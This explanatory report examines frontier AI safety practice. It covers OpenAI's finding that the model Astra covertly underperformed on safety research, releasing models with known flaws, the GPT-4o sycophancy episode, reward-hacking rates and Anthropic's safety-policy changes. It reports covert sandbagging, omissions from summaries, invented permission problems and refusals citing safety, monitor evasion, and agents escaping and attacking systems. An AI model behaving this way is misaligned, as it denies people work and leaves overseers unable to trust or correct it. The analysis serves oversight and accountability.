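Open refusals explain little of the gap, which shrank from 6 percentage points to 5 when OpenAI excluded them. It shrank to 4.7 points when OpenAI also excluded attempts in which Astra wrote in its chain of thought that it would hold back, and to 0.75 points when OpenAI excluded every attempt in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt. So the doubts seem to be connected with the poor work, even when Astra didn't write that it would hold back. They may not have caused it, because whatever made Astra hesitate could also have made it work badly.

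Astra did the same thing in ordinary use. In 0.25% of employees' safety requests and 0.11% of their capabilities requests, it wrote that it would withhold help without telling the user. These are minimum figures, because most of the underperformance in the experiment left no such trace. In one case, Astra decided not to offer a code fix because the fix might help an experiment that trained a model to evade monitoring. In another, it left a grading model's reasoning out of data it had been asked to export, and chose not to mention this in its summary.

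Such errors can make a company overconfident. If a model uses less than its full ability to get past a monitor, the monitor looks better than it is. A researcher may also give up on a good idea because the model's output described it as impossible.

#### What might have caused it

OpenAI has some possible explanations but has not found the exact cause. The gap grew from close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning to 6 points by the end. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training scored quiet underperformance more favourably than either an open refusal or a complete answer. Training on such scores would teach a model to look helpful while holding back.

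OpenAI also suspects that a set of example answers Astra learned to imitate contributed to the behaviour. Training on these examples made models more likely to invent permission problems and to stop work, citing safety. When OpenAI subtracted the effect of the examples from Astra's weights, the gap disappeared. But further experiments did not show that the examples alone could produce the behaviour, and companies don't normally train models by subtracting weights this way.

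The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Much safety research looks dangerous because it involves writing attacks or training models to misbehave. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks these tasks are similar enough to what models learn to refuse that models do them badly, but not so similar that models refuse outright. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half, which fits this account. OpenAI searched many of Astra's chains of thought and found no sign that it was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as part of a plan. But OpenAI could not rule out motives that Astra did not write down, and Astra is unusually good at controlling what it writes.

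Others put less weight on the motive. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that an aligned model would just say it did not want to help. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz also quotes Keltan, who makes videos about AI risk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Keltan had noticed in September that Astra put subtle mistakes into work for MIRI but not into work for a youth arts charity. This is only an anecdote, from someone who admits to disliking OpenAI, but it predates the study and describes much the same behaviour.

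A harmless motive is reassuring about Astra's intentions but much less so about the research. Poor safety work affects any successor trained or tested with it, whether the model that did the work was scheming or just uncomfortable with the task.

### Can safety research keep up by using the same models?

The best defence of automated research is that safety researchers need it too. If AI doubles the pace of capabilities research while people do safety research at the old speed, safety falls further behind with each new model. Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors suggests that agents can do useful safety work quickly and cheaply. Anthropic also says that models might find solutions to alignment that people have not, or be wise enough to halt development if they find none.

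This argument is close to decisive for a company that will keep building stronger models anyway, since it would be strange to let Claude or Astra work on everything except safety. But the argument does not show that automated safety research will be enough, and critics doubt that it will be.

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, argued in response to the Astra study that such surprises mean developers have "no idea what's going on in there" and should back off before they begin a loop of recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz warns that a misaligned model could make sure its successor is misaligned too. The loop would then spread the fault faster than people could find it.

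Even well-meaning models may help capabilities more than safety. They learn fastest where a computer can score the result, as it can in much capabilities research, such as making a program run faster. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. A proof that a model is trustworthy is much harder to score. The agents' success with weak supervisors was on a safety problem for which people had already defined a numerical score.

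Astra's behaviour would widen this difference. If the loss in OpenAI's test carried over to real projects, a model that made capabilities research twice as fast would make safety research only about 1.25 times as fast.

Some of this is fixable. Matched tasks are an easy way to look for the problem, and because they do not depend on reading a model's reasoning, they become more valuable as that reasoning becomes less informative. A company could run them on every new model before its safety team relies on it. Researchers can also give the same work to two different models and compare the results, since the stalled project at OpenAI recovered as soon as someone tried another model. This works only if the models do not share the same flaw, and a shared flaw is more likely when one model helped to train the other.

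OpenAI says it is developing new tests and monitors for covert underperformance. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it rates "High" for AI research. In OpenAI's tests, that model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

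## Does releasing models with known flaws teach enough to justify the harm?

Companies often release a model after their own tests have found a flaw in it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI generally defends releasing models in steps on the grounds that people's use of a model reveals problems no test would, which helps make later models safer. This is a good reason to release a model that may have undiscovered flaws, but a much weaker reason to release one with a flaw the company already knows about.

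### The case for learning from use

OpenAI's argument came from its experience with GPT-3, which it began opening to outside developers in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes starting with a few users, piloting new uses and widening access as the company learned. OpenAI had prepared largely for political disinformation. It later caught hundreds of people and groups misusing the model, often in ways it had not expected, or not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

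Use also showed that one safeguard did little. OpenAI feared that people would generate long disinformation articles, so it limited how much text the model could write at once. In a pilot, the limit hardly affected how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short misleading posts might be the greater danger. This would have been hard to learn in a laboratory because it depended on what people chose to do with the model.

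In 2025, OpenAI restated the argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company no longer expected AI to reach human level in one sudden jump. It argued that if each system is only somewhat stronger than the last, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because experience with one system helps make the next one safe and society has time to adapt. But if a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI said it might limit the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed.

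The argument for releasing models in steps assumes that successive models are fairly similar. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, said that this approach works best when releases are frequent and the changes are small (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's systems would be that small.

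The argument also assumes that a company can undo a release. When Sam Altman delayed a model with downloadable weights in July 2025, he explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. A company that discovers a flaw in such a model can warn people, but cannot make them stop using the model.

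### Brundage's regret

Miles Brundage, first author of the 2022 article, used to head policy research at OpenAI. After leaving, he objected to the company's 2025 account of GPT-2, a much weaker model that it had at first held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI now described this as outsized caution that came from expecting a sudden jump. Brundage replied that the company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was already iterative deployment. Nolan quotes his worry that people with concerns would now need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that the rule would be "otherwise, just keep shipping".

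Brundage went further in October 2026, when David Robinson resigned over OpenAI's safety culture. Brundage wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He said it might briefly have made sense in the days of GPT-3, but made no sense now that people had linked many deaths to AI. He still thought companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. He objected to releasing models with "already-known" flaws, which gets products out faster but doesn't help anyone learn sooner.

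An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told Brundage not to regret it. In an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints, roon called iterative deployment a massive success and argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this because of iterative deployment. Brundage answered that people use the term for very different things. He didn't regret getting real-world experience, only failing to foresee that the term would give "license to sloppiness".

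Roon is right that experience revealed much of the danger, but a lot of that experience came before any public release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The model that posted on GitHub against instructions was in limited use by OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the GitHub case as support for iterative deployment. The company's tests had missed the behaviour, so it turned the failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. This is good evidence for letting a few people use a model under close monitoring before wide release, but it does not show that the public needed access. A company also learns little from limited use unless someone monitors it. OpenAI published the article on July 20, the day it worked out that agents in an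 unmonitored test had probably broken into Hugging Face.

Some flaws are too rare to appear in a small trial. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong in a way nobody anticipated. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one. A trial release covering a million conversations would include about ten, which might be enough for the company to notice a pattern. If 500 million people each had one conversation, about 5,000 would go wrong. The company would probably learn most of what it needed from the first few dozen, and it might learn very little from any of them if it already knew about the flaw.

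### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of one bad release, an update to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning that combines several scores, including scores for whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

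A useful score can do harm if it is given too much weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main score gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.7, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If the users' ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.94 to 0.72. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.7, and training makes flattery more likely.

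OpenAI believes something similar happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The automated test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

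OpenAI followed the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

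The flaw does not fit neatly into either of Brundage's categories. OpenAI had not measured the model's sycophancy, so it did not knowingly release a sycophantic model, but it knew about the risk and some of its testers sensed that something was wrong. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem, and OpenAI began adding such tests to its release process afterwards.

OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Only real use could reveal this, but people were already using the earlier version that way, so the company could have studied them without releasing the update.

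The episode led OpenAI to promise that it would treat faults such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before their general release. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic.

The people who used the faulty version had not volunteered to test it. Shah (2026), in *Ship it, then apologize*, objects to treating the public as "a beta-testing population whose complaints double as quality assurance". Shah asks only that companies give weight to the time and trust of the people who use their products, and does not think AI development has to slow drastically.

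### Advertising, engagement and the lawsuits

OpenAI could roll back a bad update within days, but some companies may have a lasting financial reason to want agreeable answers. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, warned that advertising in ChatGPT could create one. In an essay described by Scripps News, Hitzig pointed out that people tell ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and careers. An advertising business built on these conversations could give OpenAI an incentive to influence users in ways nobody knows how to understand or prevent. Hitzig compared this to Facebook's mistakes and thought OpenAI might already be giving up its principles to maximise engagement.

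This warning about incentives does not show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep people talking. But such training would be harder to notice than the flattery of April 2025. A model that made people slightly more dependent on it each month would probably improve OpenAI's usage figures, which the company reviews along with other data before releasing an update.

In separate lawsuits filed on October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and of misleading them about its safety. They allege that this design has done serious harm and that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, encouraged dangerous behaviour and helped users plan violence, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to bar OpenAI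 from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

Florida sued in June. It later asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

OpenAI replied that no system is perfect. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, OpenAI also offered to work with the states on realistic industry-wide rules. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that nobody has proved the allegations in court.

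Whether these cases support Brundage depends heavily on what OpenAI knew and when. A private lawsuit from late 2025 alleges that the company released its model despite known safety issues. If a court agreed, the release would be a clear example of what he objects to. If OpenAI could not have foreseen the harm, the case would look more like the kind of harm that comes with learning from use.

That excuse is harder to make for recent models, because the companies have been warned about the problem. In December 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, citing at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part.

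### How much one known flaw varies

A company might defend releasing a flawed model by saying that nobody knows how to fix the flaw. Tests published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI security company, make this defence difficult for reward hacking. Gray Swan compared how often models cheated across 25 scenarios, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports these results:

| Model | Company | Cheating rate |
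|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Some companies have evidently learned to greatly reduce cheating, so a company that releases a model with a cheating rate above 50% is releasing it with a problem that can be solved.

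The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* supports the same conclusion. It reports cheating in all the institute's tests of what models can do. According to CyberScoop, more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers attributed the cheating to how companies train and align their models. If they are right, companies can work on the problem before release.

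Gray Swan's figures come from a limited set of scenarios, and a model's cheating rate there may differ from its rate in ordinary work. A good result on one flaw is also weak evidence about the others. Attackers who hid malicious instructions in the material a model was given succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which was among the best at resisting them, and 94.3% of the time against a model from Nvidia. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated, but in some of OpenAI's tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors.

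According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. Co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that publishing the results will start a "race to the top". Published comparisons could help by showing customers that they do not have to accept a particular flaw.

### Testing time and safety reports

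In 2025 critics often complained that companies were not looking hard enough for flaws or not promptly disclosing what they found. The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI was giving some testers days to evaluate new models, compared with months for earlier models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its safety report weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI also released the faulty GPT-4o update without announcing it, and later admitted that it had included too little about the changes in its release notes.

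When a developer publishes a report late, people use the model for weeks before outsiders can see what the developer knew. The leading companies now publish sooner. OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day of release, September 3, 2026, and revised it six days later to stress that a lack of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

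OpenAI had also slowed that release to do more testing. In August it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later concluded that Astra did reach that level, and that it was the first such model the company planned to release. A limited set of organisations got access first, and ChatGPT's paying customers were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). In a few days OpenAI could notice an obvious fault, but it probably could not learn much about a rare one.

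Frequent releases also limit how long a company can test each model. OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so it could not have spent months testing the second model after finishing the first.

Promptly reporting a flaw does not justify releasing a model that has it. GPT-6 Astra's system card disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and OpenAI released it anyway. On September 28 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but that it also attacked targets it had described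 as real.

At launch, OpenAI had reported that the model was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. That result and the institute's can both be true, since the tests were different. But the institute found the problem in a simulation, which does not require millions of users, so OpenAI could in principle have found it before release.

### Two models that companies held back

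On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it was cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's dishonesty and overstepping. The company had designed the model to do harder tasks with less help and planned to use it in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

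Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had given users' approval of the GPT-4o update more weight than testers' doubts. This time it gave up a more useful model because of how the model behaved, as it had promised after the GPT-4o update. Roon could fairly count this as a lesson learned from a release. It also supports Brundage, because OpenAI found the flaws in its own tests, without needing the public to use the model.

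The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, just before its developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched its own new model, Sonnet 5.5. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks it "incredibly worrying" that a private company makes such decisions at all, since competitors have strong reasons to be less careful.

It is also unclear how high OpenAI's standard is. Press accounts describe GPT-6.1 Astra mainly as worse than its predecessor. A company that compares each model with the last can stop its models from getting worse, but may release them with the same flaw for years.

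Anthropic took a different approach with its Mythos models, which only selected partners could use at first, through a programme called Glasswing. The delay before general release was only partly Anthropic's choice. In the spring, the White House asked the company not to widen access further, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials feared that the wrong people would gain access to the model's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. They had no legal power to enforce the request. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

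OpenAI and Google now also limit their most capable hacking configurations to vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI did something similar in 2020, when it gave a small group access to GPT-3 first. This lets the company learn from real use while far fewer people can misuse the model.

Vetted access works less well for flaws like sycophancy. Security professionals looking for bugs would learn little about how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager or someone losing touch with reality. To learn about that before a general release, a company would have to test the model with volunteers from the wider public for weeks or months and have some way to notice when one was coming to harm.

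## Can companies be trusted to write and report on their own rules?

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it applied its own standard to its own test results. Companies make most of their safety decisions this way. Critics worry that companies loosen their safety frameworks when models get close to the frameworks' limits, and that companies have too much control over what outsiders see.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

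Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted largely of rules requiring Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain level of capability. ASL-3, for example, covers models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the most important consequence, which is that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not get the safeguards ready in time.

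Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. This was in a footnote, and many people took the pause to be a firm promise.

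Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. Several of them came at about the time a rule began to matter.

| Date | What changed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The longest gap allowed between full rounds of testing rose from three months to six | Anthropic had finished its latest round three days late |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Anthropic was about to release its first ASL-3 model |
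| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped the promise to pause and the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work | Two weeks earlier, it had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed that threshold |
| July 2026 | Anthropic revised its remaining threshold for automated research, for the second time in four months | Five weeks later, it published a risk report that judged its models against the threshold |

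Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change. The three-month limit had pushed staff to test often rather than well. Anthropic thought the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, so the danger hardly changed if a few employees could steal the weights.

If AI tools double what researchers can do while new ideas become twice as hard to find, progress continues at its old pace. Under the July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, this does not count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives little reason to expect a runaway one. That is reasonable, but METR's estimate of the speed-up was so close to the limit that whether Anthropic has crossed it depends largely on the exact definition.

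Anthropic made some changes less visible than others. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said a later revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic did not mention the promise's removal on the main page listing the policy's versions, although it did in a marked-up PDF linked from that page.

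### What version 3 still promises

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security strong enough to stop most state hackers, roughly RAND's SL4, is now one of these measures. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it already had.

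Williams and Freund say Anthropic has changed the starting point of its safety commitments. It used to promise strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now promises weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up research:

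- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are all careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

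Neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor, when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest. Anthropic has since added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report, published every three to six months. It calls the goals public targets, not hard commitments. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve if the two officials justify going ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous too.

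Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model above the research threshold and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusion. Anthropic and its governing bodies decide whether both conditions are met. Since April 2026, however, the Trust has been able to request a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewer.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

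Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his personal reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and thinks the early versions relied on some bad guesses.

One guess, that tests would show clearly when a model became dangerous, appears to have been wrong. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models gave little help to people trying to make biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects long periods like this, when a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. He fears that a company that paused alone during such a period would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

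Another guess was that the required safeguards would be achievable. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from state hackers by then without halting development, possibly for years, or causing a comparable slowdown.

He also thinks the promise made it harder to assess risk honestly. Declaring a model over the line would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model was not. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgments.

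Others at Anthropic emphasised competition. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Karnofsky's point about pressure is persuasive, but it does not show that Anthropic had to drop the promise. The pressure arose because the same company judged the model and faced the consequences of the verdict. Letting an outside body judge the model would also have reduced that pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz endorses a related criticism, that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, this is evidence against letting companies govern themselves.

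The old policy did work in some areas. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. This needed cooperation from many busy teams, and having a public goal backed by the leadership helped to secure it. The goal was ambitious, but the company could meet it without stopping its main work. This suggests a company's own rules can be effective when it can follow them without giving up too much.

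### Did Anthropic break its word?

Many people relied on Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company, and another says people made career decisions because of it. The first critic argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

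Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the wrong impression. But he says he always expected a new kind of policy to change a lot, and that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He also wrote publicly about such exceptions before and after joining the company.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for a company to admit that it would not pause than to make promises it will not keep. They also value the risk reports, because no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

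But they think losing the explicit promise to pause matters, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A company that publishes a report admitting the risk is too high, then goes ahead, will probably face a milder reaction. They also worry that other companies will drop their own promises without publishing more in return.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on how much weight one gives the footnote and what its employees said. Either way, outsiders would be unwise to rely on a voluntary promise to stop, because the company can withdraw the promise before it has to stop.

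### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI had added an exception of its own ten months earlier. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may change its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first meet four conditions:

1. Confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed.
2. Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
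3. Assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

These conditions make the exception narrower than a general right to follow competitors. Public acknowledgement is especially useful because outsiders could at least hold OpenAI to it. But OpenAI judges whether it has met the other conditions, and a careless rival makes some of them easier to meet, because once a dangerous model is on the market, a company can plausibly argue that a second one adds little risk.

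Exceptions like this can also build on each other. Suppose three companies score 80 on an invented scale of protection, and one drops to 40. A second could drop to 50 and still be more protective than the first. The third could then point to both and drop to 50 too. Each company might have followed its own rules, but the two more careful companies would have cut their protection by more than a third.

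### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Outsiders could correct some of these problems if they had enough access and could publish what they found. Several companies gave outside reviewers access in 2026, on very different terms.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, published in May | The strongest internal models, their raw reasoning and other private information | Withdraw without explanation, or remove details about itself |
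| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, July and August | Records of the agents' activity, at OpenAI's offices, for six days | Decide which dates and records the investigators could examine |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | Anthropic's internal version of its risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| METR's work inside Anthropic, from October | Much the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Redact a few agreed kinds of information |

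The pilot was an improvement in one respect, because the companies could not block the final report, whereas METR had to submit some of its earlier reports for approval. But companies were allowed to leave silently, and METR gave each one a private report before the company approved anything for publication. A company with bad results could have left at that point without readers knowing it had taken part, which could have hidden the most important result.

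METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it did not object to most redactions. It says this was partly because its work depends on good relationships with them. That dependence is one-sided, since METR needs the companies' permission to do its job.

The Hugging Face investigation had the tightest limits. OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days, then invited them back twice, according to The Indian Express. Ajeya Cotra of METR said their view of the incident changed "in big ways" during the six days, and they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If they had stopped after two days, they would probably have published a seriously incomplete account.

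Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that the investigators could not use the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. The investigators could examine only events from June 26 to July 13, although the trouble started weeks earlier and continued afterwards. That period excluded most of the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research computers, which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face.

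METR had asked for much more in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could then test whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the company's fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this might take months.

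OpenAI still let outsiders publish an embarrassing report, though it did not have to. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, and METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

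OpenAI has since allowed a deeper look at one of its defences, its internal monitoring system. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses. This is a good argument for outside access, since OpenAI relies heavily on the system.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to go further by using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with about as much access as an employee. An ordinary evaluator might get a nearly finished model for a few weeks, while an embedded one can watch the model being trained, ask staff why they made a decision, and check whether the company does what it has promised.

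Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October 2026, including company laptops and office space. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can publicly describe the kind of information removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. This is much better than a veto, because readers can learn that something is missing and whether an informed outsider thinks it matters.

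So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic has two lower levels of outside evaluator, and those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get much larger teams. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Bank inspectors also work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

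#### The dispute over Accenture

On September 18, Anthropic announced its first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which could pay for a far larger team than METR's.

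Accenture already does business with Anthropic. The two announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator in this position might soften a report to protect a valuable partnership, even if nobody asks it to.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or tie their payment to their findings. Accenture does not seem to meet the condition about other business.

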